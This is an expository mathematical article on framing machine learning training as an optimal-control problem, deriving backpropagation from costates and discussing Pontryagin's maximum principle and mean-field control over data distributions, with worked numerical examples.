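# Machine learning training as an optimal-control problem over a data distribution

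## What are state, control, cost and policy, and where do they sit in machine learning?

Optimal control theory is the mathematics of steering a changing system at the lowest total cost, for instance bringing a rocket into orbit on the least fuel. Training a machine learning model is also a search for a lowest cost. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its average error on a body of data is small. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, date the link between the two fields to the 1980s, when researchers observed that backpropagation, the main technique for training neural networks, is closely related to optimal control. A more recent link came with residual networks, whose layer-by-layer equations resemble the steps a computer takes to solve a differential equation.

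Training can be treated as a control problem in three ways. The weights can control how activations change from layer to layer, the update rule or the data can control how the weights change during training, or the network can be the controller, producing an output for each input. The terms state, control, cost and policy refer to different things in each version.

### Supervised training

Supervised training starts from pairs of an input $x$ and a target $y$: photographs, say, and the names of the animals in them. A neural network turns the input into an output in stages called layers. In the plainest kind of network, each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives (the activations) by a matrix of weights and passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A residual layer adds its result to what came in, so the activations change by increments:

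$$x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t, \theta_t).$$

The index $t$ numbers the layers, starting from zero. The input is $x_0$, the output after $T$ layers is $x_T$, the weights of layer $t$ are $\theta_t$, and all the weights together are $\theta$. A loss function $\Phi(x_T, y)$ measures the mismatch between the output and the target $y$, for example as the squared distance between them.

The probability distribution that generates the pairs is the data distribution, written $\mu$. The expected loss over it is the population risk, and this is the number that a developer would like to be small. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole distribution. What the developer has is a finite sample of $N$ pairs, and the average loss over that sample is the empirical risk:

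$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,y)\sim\mu}\,\Phi(x_T, y), \qquad R_N(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(x_T^i, y^i).$$

The gap between the two matters because a network with enough weights can do very well on its sample by memorising it. E, Han and Li (2018) also point out in *A Mean-Field Optimal Control Formulation of Deep Learning* that the solution of the sampled problem is typically a random variable, because a different draw of $N$ pairs would have led to different weights.

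Gradient descent is the usual way to look for good weights. The gradient $\nabla R_N(\theta)$ points in the direction in weight space in which the empirical risk rises fastest, so the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla R_N(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A full pass over the sample for every step would take too much computation, so practitioners estimate the gradient on a minibatch, a small random subset of the pairs. The minibatch therefore approximates the sample, which itself approximates the distribution that defines the population risk. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) treats this as a problem of partial observation, in which the training loss is a noisy version of the loss on unseen data.

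### Heating a house

Control theory has its own vocabulary, and a heating system is enough to introduce it. Suppose a house stands at 10 degrees at five in the morning, it is 0 degrees outside, and the owner wants 20 degrees at seven. The temperature is the state, the quantity that evolves and that someone steers. The heat from the boiler in each hour is the control, the quantity open to choice. If the house loses a fifth of its temperature difference with the outside every hour, the state obeys

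$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the heat supplied in hour $t$, measured in degrees. The cost has two parts. Fuel is a running cost, which accumulates along the way, and a penalty for missing 20 degrees at seven is a final cost. In general form the number to minimise is $\Phi(x_T) + \sum_t L(x_t, u_t)$, with $\Phi$ now the final cost and $L$ the running cost.

Some of the heat supplied in the first hour leaks away before seven, so heating late is cheaper. If the boiler can supply at most 10 degrees an hour, and the penalty is high enough that missing the target is never worthwhile, the best plan is to supply 4.5 degrees in the first hour and the full 10 in the second. The house is then at 12.5 degrees at six and 20 at seven.

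A timer programmed with those two numbers is open-loop control, because it follows a schedule fixed in advance. A thermostat that reads the temperature at six and sets the heat accordingly is feedback control. The rule it follows is a policy, a map from the present situation to a choice. The timer and the thermostat give the same result as long as the forecast holds. But if somebody bakes bread in the first hour, the house might already be at 14 degrees at six. The timer would still supply 10 degrees and the house would overshoot to 21.2, whereas the thermostat would supply 8.8 and bring it to 20.

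### The three versions side by side

| | Control over layers | Control over the training run | Network as policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Layers, from input to output | Training steps | Successive inputs; one step only, if outputs have no effect on later inputs |
| State | Activations | Weights | The input, or situation |
| Control | Weights of each layer | The update, the learning rate or the data | The output, or action |
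| Cost | Loss after the last layer, plus any running penalty on weights or activations | Loss during or after the run, plus any price on large updates | Loss on each output |
| Where the data distribution enters | As the distribution of starting states and their targets | Through the loss and its minibatch estimates, or as the control itself | As the distribution of situations the network meets |
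| What a policy maps | Layer and distribution to weights | Current weights to an update | Input to output |

The weights are the control in the first column, the state in the second, and in the third they determine the policy. The notation in the literature does little to distinguish these versions. For example, *Deep Learning Theory Review* (Liu and Theodorou, 2019) uses the same subscript $t$ for layers in one part and for training iterations in another.

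In control over layers, the starting state is an input drawn from the data distribution along with its target. Nothing is random after that draw, since the layer equation determines the activations. The cost may be only a final cost, as in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), a survey of control problems over long time spans. E and colleagues add a running cost $L(x_t, \theta_t)$, which acts as a regulariser, a term that discourages extreme weights. An ordinary trained network is open-loop in this version because training fixes the weights of every layer and the network then applies them to every input, much as the timer heats the house whether or not the oven is on.

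When the training run is the process being controlled, each time step is a weight update rather than a layer. Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, proposed treating an optimisation algorithm as a policy, so that a computer could search for better ones. Their state contains the current weights together with the loss values and gradients met so far, and the action is the next step in weight space. Gradient descent is then the policy that returns minus the learning rate times the latest gradient. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) restates the scheme more briefly, with the current weights as the state and the proposed update as the action. Because the update depends on the current weights, gradient descent is feedback control here, even though the network it trains is open-loop when layers are the time steps. Training can also be controlled open-loop, most commonly with a learning-rate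 schedule fixed in advance. *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks* (2023) studies another open-loop case, a signal that influences how a network learns and is planned in full at time zero.

In the network-as-policy version, the trained network is the policy. Li and Malik give the general definition from reinforcement learning, which studies learning from the consequences of actions. A policy is a probability distribution over actions given the current state. A language model fits this definition if the text so far is the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action.

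### Three meanings of "policy"

The last row of the table causes most of the confusion, because the word "policy" can refer to one kind of policy at the start of an argument and another by the end.

The optimal policy that E and colleagues analyse maps a layer, and the distribution of activations and targets at that layer, to a choice of weights. The policy therefore adjusts the weights to the distribution, but it does not follow that a trained network, which maps inputs to outputs, adapts when its inputs change. E and colleagues note that in usual deep learning the weights stay fixed at inference, the stage at which people use the trained network. Selective state-space models such as Mamba, which Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe, come closer to feedback because they compute some of their weight matrices from the current input. But training fixes the parameters of that computation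 too, and the computation responds to the current input rather than to the distribution.

Using the word "policy" for both gradient descent and the network it produces also does not show that both are policies for lowering the loss. The update rule uses the gradient of the loss, but a classifier in use receives only a photograph, without a target or a loss value. Whether training can still produce a network that pursues low loss is a serious question, but answering it requires an argument about what training selects.

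The optimal policy for the weights satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which describes the lowest cost achievable from a given layer and distribution onward. The equation determines which weights each layer should have, but not the order in which a training algorithm tries candidate weights or how quickly it finds good ones. Concluding from it that gradient descent takes the optimal path through weight space confuses layers with training steps.

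### When the control framing adds something

Any minimisation problem, even fitting a straight line to ten points, can be written as a control problem. To minimise a function $F(\theta)$, the state can start at zero and take a single step to $x_1 = \theta$, with $F(x_1)$ as the final cost. Every term of control theory now refers to something, but the reformulation adds nothing new. At a smooth minimum the theory requires the gradient of $F$ to be zero, which ordinary calculus already requires. Adding more steps does not help by itself. If $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and there is no cost on the steps, every sequence that ends at the minimum is equally good, so the theory does not determine the route.

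Many learning rules can be rewritten as natural gradient descent, which is gradient descent with a different measure of distance in weight space. This amounts to multiplying the gradient by a positive definite matrix. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove that the rewriting is possible for a wide class of rules that improve a performance measure over a given time window, given a suitable choice of loss and matrix. The proofs need only elementary linear algebra and calculus. The theorem is useful for comparing rules, but if we know only that a particular rule is natural gradient descent, we know little more than that it improves performance.

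For a problem to be a substantive control problem rather than a relabelled one, the order of its steps has to matter. *Machine Learning and Control Theory* (Bensoussan, Li and colleagues, 2020) classes supervised learning as static optimisation and control theory as dynamic optimisation, and notes that deep networks add a variable that is time "or ordered like time". Order matters in the heating example because early heat leaks away, and in a deep network because the third layer can only work on what the first two have passed to it. In a training run, whether order matters depends on the cost. Vastola and colleagues first obtain gradient descent from a static, one-step problem that trades lowering the loss against keeping the step short. They then let the cost run over the whole future path, so that a step also matters for where it leaves the weights.

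A constraint can make the control framing informative even when the dynamics are simple. In control over layers, the important constraint is that every example passes through the same weights. *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* (2018) describes the dynamics as almost decoupled across samples, and E and colleagues locate the coupling in the shared control. In a small example, a single layer adds a number $u$ to its input. The input 0 has target 1, and the input 1 has target 0. If each example could have its own $u$, the choices $1$ and $-1$ would bring both losses to zero. With one shared $u$, the average squared error is $\tfrac12[(u-1)^2 + (u+1)^2] = u^2 + 1$, so the best choice is $u = 0$, with a loss of 1. This loss comes entirely from sharing $u$, and the best $u$ would change if one example occurred more often than the other.

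The other thing that can make control terms informative is feedback, where a model's outputs affect its later inputs. A classifier that labels unrelated photographs is a policy by definition, but its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, so calling the labels "actions" only renames them. When a language model writes text, each new token joins the input used to compute the next one, a process that Rodríguez Abella and colleagues compare to a feedback loop. An early mistake can then lead to inputs that the model would not otherwise have received.

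We can therefore test any claim stated in the language of control by asking which dynamics, constraint or feedback its conclusion depends on. If the conclusion would hold without any of them, it is a fact about minimisation, and only its vocabulary comes from control theory.

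## How does backpropagation follow from optimal control?

Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is used in gradient descent, in one sweep from the last layer back to the first. In control over layers, where the activations are the state and the weights are the control, backpropagation follows from the standard method for minimising a function under constraints. The sweep passes back the costate, which is control theory's term for minus the derivative of the remaining cost with respect to the state.

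### The derivation for a residual network

In the residual layer $x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t, \theta_t)$, $x_t$ is the skip connection and $f$ is the correction that the layer adds. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues write the correction as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. Networks without skip connections become very hard to train as they get deeper, and adding skip connections made training reliable for networks with hundreds of layers.

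Take a single example with input $x_0$ and target $y$, and leave out any running cost. Training should find weights that make $\Phi(x_T, y)$ small, and $x_T$ depends on the weights through all $T$ layers. Instead of substituting each layer into the next, we can treat the activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ as unknowns in their own right and impose the layer equations as constraints. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a vector $p_{t+1}$ to each constraint and adds the products to the loss:

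$$\mathcal{L} = \Phi(x_T, y) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} p_{t+1}^\top \big[\, x_{t+1} - x_t - f(x_t, \theta_t) \,\big].$$

At a constrained minimum, the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to each group of variables is zero. The derivative with respect to $p_{t+1}$ is the bracket, so setting it to zero gives the layer equation. The forward pass solves these equations in order, starting from the input.

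The activations come next. The final $x_T$ appears in the loss and in the last bracket, while an intermediate $x_t$ appears in two brackets, once as the output of a layer and once as the input to the next. Setting these derivatives to zero gives

$$p_T = -\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_T}, \qquad p_t = p_{t+1} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x_t, \theta_t)\right)^{\!\top} p_{t+1}.$$

The first equation gives the multiplier at the output, and the second gives each earlier layer's multiplier from the next layer's. This recursion is the backward pass, and the multipliers are the costates in the control problem.

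That leaves the weights, for which

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_t} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}(x_t, \theta_t)\right)^{\!\top} p_{t+1}.$$

At an optimum this derivative would also be zero. But the states and costates depend on all the weights, and Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe the full set of equations as analytically intractable. Training therefore satisfies the first two conditions exactly and, for the third, moves each weight a small step against the derivative.

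The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\theta_t$ is also the gradient of the loss. When the activations satisfy the layer equations, every bracket is zero and $\mathcal{L}$ equals the loss for any multipliers. A small change in $\theta_t$ affects $\mathcal{L}$ directly and also through all later activations. But with the multipliers from the backward pass, the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the activations is zero, so only the direct effect remains. With several examples, each has its own states and costates, and the gradient is the average over the examples.

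### A network with two weights

Suppose every layer holds a single number and the correction is $f(x, \theta) = \theta x$, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta_t x_t$. The input is $x_0 = 1$, the weights are $\theta_0 = 0.1$ and $\theta_1 = 0.2$, the target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The forward pass gives $x_1 = 1.1$ and $x_2 = 1.1 \times 1.2 = 1.32$. The backward pass starts from $p_2 = 2 - 1.32 = 0.68$ and gives $p_1 = 1.2 \times 0.68 = 0.816$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta_t$ is $-p_{t+1} x_t$.

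| $t$ | State $x_t$ | Costate $p_t$ | Weight $\theta_t$ | Gradient for $\theta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not needed | 0.1 | −0.816 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.816 | 0.2 | −0.748 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.68 | | |

Since the costate $p_1$ is 0.816, raising $x_1$ by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.0082. Recomputing the output with $x_1 = 1.11$ shows that the loss falls by 0.0081. Both gradients are negative, so both weights should rise. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes them to 0.1816 and 0.2748, which moves the output to about 1.51 and cuts the loss from 0.231 to 0.122.

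We could find the same gradients by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network, but this takes an extra forward pass for every weight. The backward pass computes them all together, which is why backpropagation remains practical for very large networks.

Without the skip connection, the layer in this example would be $x_{t+1} = \theta_t x_t$, and the backward pass would multiply the costate by 0.2 instead of 1.2. After ten such layers, only about a ten-millionth of the costate would remain, and the early weights would receive almost no gradient. This is the vanishing-gradient problem, which residual networks mitigate.

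### Where the method came from

Control theorists calculated gradients by backpropagation before neural-network researchers adopted the method. *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) credits the calculation to Kelley in 1960 and to a 1975 work by Bryson. In the 1980s backpropagation became a practical way to train networks with several layers, and in 1988 Yann LeCun pointed out its connection with optimal control. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues call the derivation through Lagrange multipliers the classical connection.

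The continuous-time version is more recent. In 2017 the mathematician Weinan E, who also co-authored the paper by Li and colleagues, proposed treating a deep network as a dynamical system. Newer derivations include one in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026), which restates backpropagation as the costate equation of a residual network within a much broader theory.

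### Recovering backpropagation from continuous time

The forward Euler method is the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. It evaluates the slope at the start of a time step and follows that slope to the end. A residual layer has the same form, so we can read it as one Euler step for $\dot{x} = f(x, \theta)$, where the dot denotes the rate of change with depth. (How closely trained networks follow such an equation is an empirical matter.) The costate then obeys a differential equation too:

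$$\dot{p} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} p.$$

Deep learning practitioners normally fix the layers first and then derive the gradient. Li and colleagues instead derive the optimality conditions in continuous time and then divide time into layers. The two approaches agree only if the costate equation is discretized with the right method.

In the two-weight network the costate equation is $\dot{p} = -\theta p$. Forward Euler with a step of one gives $p_2 = p_1 - 0.2\,p_1$, so $p_1 = 0.68 / 0.8 = 0.85$. The correct value is 0.816, so the gradient for the first weight would be about 4% too large. The semi-implicit Euler method keeps the forward step for the state but evaluates the slope of the costate at the end of the step. This gives $p_2 = p_1 - 0.2\,p_2$, so $p_1 = 1.2 \times 0.68 = 0.816$, which is what backpropagation computes.

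Rodríguez Abella and colleagues show that the semi-implicit scheme also reproduces backpropagation for residual networks in general, while forward Euler on both equations does not. Li and colleagues had already noted this pairing in their discrete algorithm, which for residual networks amounts to a forward step for the state and a backward step for the costate.

The reason is that costates measure how shifts in the activations affect the loss. If the activations at layer $t$ shift by a small amount $\delta x_t$, the predicted fall in the loss is $p_t^\top \delta x_t$. This product must stay the same when the shift is carried forward to the next layer. In the example, a shift in $x_1$ grows by a factor of 1.2 on its way to $x_2$, so $p_1$ must be 1.2 times $p_2$. The semi-implicit method preserves this product exactly, and mathematicians call methods that preserve such structure symplectic.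 Forward Euler's error shrinks as the steps get smaller, but for a network with a given number of layers, its costates do not give the exact gradient.

### Maximising the Hamiltonian

Up to this point the condition on the weights has been that a derivative equals zero. Pontryagin's maximum principle replaces it with a stronger one. For each layer, define the Hamiltonian

$$H_t(x, p, \theta) = p^\top \big[x + f(x, \theta)\big] - L(x, \theta),$$

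where $L$ is the running cost. The principle keeps the forward and backward passes (with an extra term in the backward pass if the running cost depends on the activations). It then requires that, at every layer, the optimal weights give $H_t(x_t, p_{t+1}, \theta)$ its largest value among all the weights allowed. When several examples share the weights, the sum of their Hamiltonians takes the place of the single one.

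The gradient of the Hamiltonian with respect to $\theta_t$ is minus the gradient of the total cost. Li and colleagues use this to prove that replacing the maximisation with one small uphill step on the Hamiltonian gives exactly gradient descent with backpropagation.

A zero gradient is a weaker requirement than a maximum, since the Hamiltonian's gradient is also zero at minima and saddle points. If the weights must stay within bounds and the best value lies on a bound, the gradient there need not be zero. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) therefore states the condition for transformer layers as a variational inequality, which means that no small change the bounds permit can raise the Hamiltonian to first order. When the optimal weights lie inside the bounds, this condition reduces to the zero-gradient equation.

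The maximum principle also makes sense for discrete weights, which can take only a few separate values, because comparing values of the Hamiltonian requires no derivative with respect to the weights. But in a network with separate layers, the principle needs an additional assumption, discussed in *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* by Qianxiao Li and Shuji Hao. For any given input, the set of outputs a layer can produce as its weights vary must be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. Ordinary trainable layers satisfy this if their weights can vary continuously, and residual layers do so after a rewriting with auxiliary variables, but layers with discrete weights generally do not.

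The principle can fail for the two-weight network if each weight must be either 0 or 0.5. The possible outputs are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, so the best choice for a target of 2 is 0.5 for both weights. The output is then slightly too high and the costates are negative, so the Hamiltonian at each layer is larger for a weight of 0 than for 0.5, and the optimal weights violate the maximum condition. This problem does not arise in continuous time, because a control that switches rapidly between 0 and 0.5 has nearly the same effect as a value in between.

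Even where the principle holds, it may be uninformative. If some weights bring the output exactly to the target and there is no running cost, every costate is zero. The Hamiltonian is then zero for all weights, so any choice of weights satisfies the principle's condition at that point. Li and Hao note that such singular cases arise especially without regularisation.

### The method of successive approximations

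The maximum principle gives conditions that optimal weights must satisfy, but not a way to find those weights. The method of successive approximations, which control theorists introduced in the early 1960s, turns these conditions into an iterative algorithm. Starting from initial weights, it repeatedly runs the forward and backward passes, then sets each layer's weights to the values that maximise the Hamiltonian at the current states and costates. After the two passes, each layer's maximisation is independent of the others, so a computer can update all layers in parallel.

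The basic method converges for linear dynamics with quadratic costs but often diverges on other problems. In the example with weights of 0 or 0.5, when both weights start at zero, the output is too low and both switch to 0.5. The output is then too high and both switch back, so the loss alternates forever between 0.5 and 0.031. This happens because the method chooses each layer's best weight using states and costates computed before the other layer's weight changed.

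Li and colleagues put a bound on this effect. If $J$ is the total cost and the weights change from $\theta$ to $\phi$, then

$$J(\phi) \le J(\theta) - \int_0^T \Delta H \, dt + C \int_0^T \left( \|\Delta f\|^2 + \|\Delta \nabla_x H\|^2 \right) dt.$$

Here $\Delta$ denotes the change that the new weights cause at the old states and costates, and $C$ is a constant. The first integral is the gain from raising the Hamiltonian, and the second is the possible damage from moving the states and costates. Gradient descent limits the damage by taking small steps, since with learning rate $\eta$ the gain is of order $\eta$ and the damage is of order $\eta^2$.

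The extended method allows larger steps by subtracting a penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho$ times the two squared changes, from the Hamiltonian before maximising it. If $\rho$ is larger than $2C$, the cost provably falls at every iteration by at least a fixed fraction of the gain in the Hamiltonian. The iterations then approach weights that satisfy an extended version of the maximum principle. This condition is weaker than the original, so the guarantee does not extend to globally optimal weights. The proof also assumes continuous time and use of the whole training set at each iteration. The evidence for minibatches is experimental.

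Li and colleagues first tested the extended method on learning the sine function with a 20-layer network of five numbers per layer, using 1,000 training points. They ran ten iterations of L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, for the maximisation. The method made good progress per iteration compared with stochastic gradient descent and two of its variants, Adagrad and Adam. When all the weights started at zero, close to a saddle point, the gradient methods tended to stall while the extended method escaped. They acknowledge that some of this advantage may come from the curvature information in L-BFGS, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the maximum principle.

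The larger test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 55,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network had ten layers, seven of them residual, and trained on minibatches of 100 images. The extended method again did well per iteration, especially early in training, but it was slower than the gradient methods in wall-clock time because maximisation took more time than the better progress per iteration saved. The comparison ran on CPUs because the L-BFGS step had no GPU version. Results were similar on a second data set of clothing images.

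### Networks with discrete weights

The maximisation is cheap when the Hamiltonian has a simple form. Li and Hao used this to train networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, which take little memory to store. A small gradient step is useless for such weights because it would lead to a forbidden value. In a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the Hamiltonian is linear in the weights, and the maximum has a simple formula. Form the matrix

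$$M_t = \sum_s p_{s,t+1}\, x_{s,t}^\top,$$

where $s$ runs over the examples, and set each weight to the sign of the corresponding entry. To prevent the oscillation described above, their algorithm adds a penalty $\rho$ on changes, so that a weight takes the sign of its entry only if the size of that entry is at least $2\rho$. It also averages $M_t$ over successive minibatches. The same kind of penalty cures the small example: with $\rho = 1$, the weights move from 0 to 0.5 and stay there.

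The matrix $M_t$ in Li and Hao's algorithm is minus the gradient that backpropagation would compute if the weights could vary continuously. The algorithm therefore uses the same information as gradient descent but has a different update rule, although Li and Hao describe it as not relying on gradients with respect to the weights.

Li and Hao compared the new algorithm with BinaryConnect, an earlier method that keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. They tested on MNIST and two collections of small colour images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The new algorithm converged quickly and reached very low training losses. On the two colour sets its final test loss and error were worse, possibly because of overfitting, and Li and Hao expect it to need more regularisation there.

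A second version also allowed weights of 0 and added a running cost for every non-zero weight. Only 0.5 to 2.5% of the trained weights were non-zero, depending on the data set, and error rates were comparable to those of the binary networks. Simply thresholding BinaryConnect did not produce sparse networks. Both new algorithms ran at a speed comparable to stochastic gradient descent because they use explicit formulas. Neither has a general proof of convergence. Discrete weights also violate the convexity assumption, so the maximum principle does not guarantee that the best weights satisfy the condition the algorithms are designed to reach.

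### Why gradient descent remains the standard method

For ordinary real-valued weights, the maximum principle often offers little beyond gradient descent. In a layer that is linear in its weights, without bounds or a running cost, the Hamiltonian has no maximum unless its gradient happens to be zero, since larger weights always increase it further. A penalty of $\rho$ times the squared change in the weights restores a maximum, at

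$$\theta_t^{\text{new}} = \theta_t + \frac{M_t}{2\rho}.$$

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/(2\rho)$. In the two-weight network, $\rho = 5$ reproduces the step taken earlier. A full maximisation can differ from a gradient step when the Hamiltonian depends on the weights in a more complicated way, or when the weights are restricted. But the maximum of a more complicated Hamiltonian usually has no explicit formula, so every training iteration must solve its own optimisation problem, which can be non-convex. Li and colleagues wrote that gradient descent could be replaced only if that problem could be solved with a reasonable amount of computation, and warned that L-BFGS could become much slower for larger networks.

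Later work has varied the method. *Deep Learning Approximation of Diffeomorphisms via Linear-Control Systems* (2021) trains a residual network by maximising at one layer and computing the resulting state before moving to the next layer. Each update therefore accounts for changes in earlier layers, but the layers can no longer be updated in parallel. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe further uses of the control view, including algorithms that treat the size of the time step as an additional control. They also report that adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately altered inputs, is more efficient when the control problem treats the network and the attacker as players in a game.

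*Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer* (2025) moves from backpropagation to dynamic programming, which uses the value function. A costate is only the slope of the remaining cost at the current activations, whereas a value function gives the lowest remaining cost for any activations, so it can produce feedback control. Li and colleagues, however, considered open-loop solutions sufficient for neural networks.

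None of this has replaced the usual practice of training networks by gradient descent. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) covers network training through automatic differentiation and stochastic optimisation, and treats the maximum principle in a separate chapter on optimal control. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe gradient descent as the customary way to look for weights that satisfy the optimality conditions, but note that it cannot be used when the weights must come from a finite set.

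## What changes when one set of weights must serve a whole data distribution?

All examples pass through the same weights, so the best weights are usually a compromise that depends on how often each input occurs. E and colleagues make this dependence explicit by treating training as the control of a distribution. In some cases no compromise is necessary because one control can steer many inputs to separate targets, and control theory has results on when this is possible.

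### The mean-field control problem

Depth is continuous in this formulation and runs from 0 to $T$, as in the limit of a residual network with very many thin layers. Nature draws an input and its target, $(x_0, y_0)$, from the data distribution $\mu_0$. The activations then follow a differential equation in which $\theta_t$ denotes the weights at depth $t$, and training minimises the expected cost over all such draws:

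$$\dot{x}_t = f(x_t, \theta_t), \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^T L(x_t, \theta_t)\,dt + \Phi(x_T, y_0)\Big].$$

Only the initial draw is random. The weights may jump from one depth to the next, as long as they stay bounded. Replacing the expectation with the average over $N$ sampled pairs gives the sampled control problem.

E and colleagues call the training problem "mean-field" because the whole population of examples shares one control, and the best control depends on the population's distribution. In control theory, the term usually describes a population whose members also react to the population as a whole, so its distribution appears in each member's equation of motion. Images in a data set do not affect one another this way. If we delete half of them and keep the weights fixed, the network processes the rest exactly as before. Batch normalisation is an exception because it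 rescales activations using their mean and variance across examples, which makes each example's path depend on the others. E and colleagues leave that case for future work.

Cipriani, Fornasier and Scagliotti (2023), in *From NeurODEs to AutoencODEs*, study the same kind of control problem and distinguish it from another "mean-field" theory of neural networks, in which the number of parameters goes to infinity. Here the data set is what becomes infinitely large. They write the dynamics directly for the distribution $\mu_t$ of activations and targets at depth $t$:

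$$\partial_t \mu_t + \nabla_x \cdot \big(f(x, \theta_t)\,\mu_t\big) = 0.$$

This equation describes a fluid that moves with a current, with none of it created or destroyed. In this form, the state is a distribution that evolves deterministically.

### One factor for two inputs

Suppose the activation is a single number and the dynamics are $\dot{x} = \theta(t)\,x$. Whatever the schedule of weights, the network multiplies every input by the same positive factor, $m = \exp\left(\int_0^T \theta(t)\,dt\right)$. The input 1 has target 2 and occurs with probability $q$, and the input −1 has target −1 and occurs otherwise. The first input needs a factor of 2 and the second a factor of 1. Under squared error the expected loss is

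$$q(m-2)^2 + (1-q)(m-1)^2 = \big(m - (1+q)\big)^2 + q(1-q),$$

so the best factor is $m = 1 + q$.

| Probability $q$ of input 1 | Best factor $m$ | Output for input 1 (target 2) | Output for input −1 (target −1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0.09 |

The optimal weights change with the distribution, even though the correct answer for each input is fixed. If both inputs occur, neither output is exactly right.

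The conflict disappears if the network can also shift its activations, with dynamics $\dot{x} = \theta(t)\,x + b(t)$. Multiplying by 1.5 and then adding 0.5 sends 1 to 2 and −1 to −1, so weights that do this are optimal for every $q$. The distribution therefore affects the best weights only when something forces a compromise, such as limited dynamics, a running cost on the weights, or an input that occurs with several different targets.

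### The value function over distributions

The mean-field value function $v(t, \mu)$ takes a distribution rather than a single set of activations. It gives the lowest expected remaining cost when the activations and targets at depth $t$ have joint distribution $\mu$.

In the shared-factor example we can write it down. The layers after depth $t$ can multiply the activations by any positive factor, and the best remaining factor and the value are

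$$m = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}, \qquad v(t,\mu) = \mathbb{E}[y^2] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]^2}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]},$$

provided that $\mathbb{E}[xy]$ is positive. At the input this gives $m = 1 + q$ and $v = q(1-q)$, as before. Now let $q = 0.5$ and suppose the first half of the network has multiplied everything by 1.2. The formula gives a remaining factor of 1.25, which makes 1.5 in total. If the first half had doubled the activations instead, the remaining factor would be 0.75, and the total would again be 1.5. The formula is a feedback policy that corrects for whatever the earlier layers did.

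In general the value function satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + \inf_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\partial_\mu v(t,\mu)(x,y)\cdot f(x,\theta) + L(x,\theta)\Big] = 0, \qquad v(T,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\Phi(x,y).$$

The derivative $\partial_\mu v(t,\mu)(x,y)$ measures how the lowest cost changes when the activations of examples at $(x,y)$ shift slightly. Along an optimal path, it is minus the costate of such an example. The weights at each depth therefore balance the running cost there against their effect on the remaining cost, averaged over all examples.

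E and colleagues prove two results about this equation. The first is that if a smooth function solves it, and some choice of weights attains the minimum for every depth and distribution, then that function is the value function and the minimising weights form an optimal feedback policy. But value functions often have kinks, where the derivative does not exist, for example where two different weight schedules are both optimal. The second result allows for kinks by showing that the value function is the equation's only viscosity solution. This weaker notion of solution replaces the derivative of $v$ with the derivatives of smooth functions that touch $v$ from above or below, and requires an inequality to hold at each point of contact. Solving the equation would give both the lowest achievable cost and, through the minimisation, weights that attain it whenever the minimum exists.

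The proof assumes that $f$, $L$ and $\Phi$ are bounded and change at a limited rate with the activations. For $f$ and $L$, the same limit must hold for all weights. The data must also have finite variance. A layer of the form $\theta\tanh(x)$ meets these conditions only if its weights stay within a bounded set. The shared-factor example, as written, violates them because $\theta x$ can be arbitrarily large. For the theorem to apply, we would have to bound $\theta$ and change the dynamics and the loss far outside the range the activations reach.

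This complete description of the optimum is very hard to use because the equation covers every possible distribution of inputs and targets, including all those the network will never be given. E and colleagues do not expect anyone to solve it over that whole space for a non-trivial learning problem.

### The averaged maximum principle

Pontryagin's maximum principle needs only the actual data distribution and the trajectories that start from it. In continuous depth the Hamiltonian is $H(x,p,\theta) = p^\top f(x,\theta) - L(x,\theta)$. Among all allowed weights, the optimal ones maximise its average over the data distribution at almost every depth:

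$$\mathbb{E}\,H(x_t, p_t, \theta_t) = \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\,H(x_t, p_t, \theta).$$

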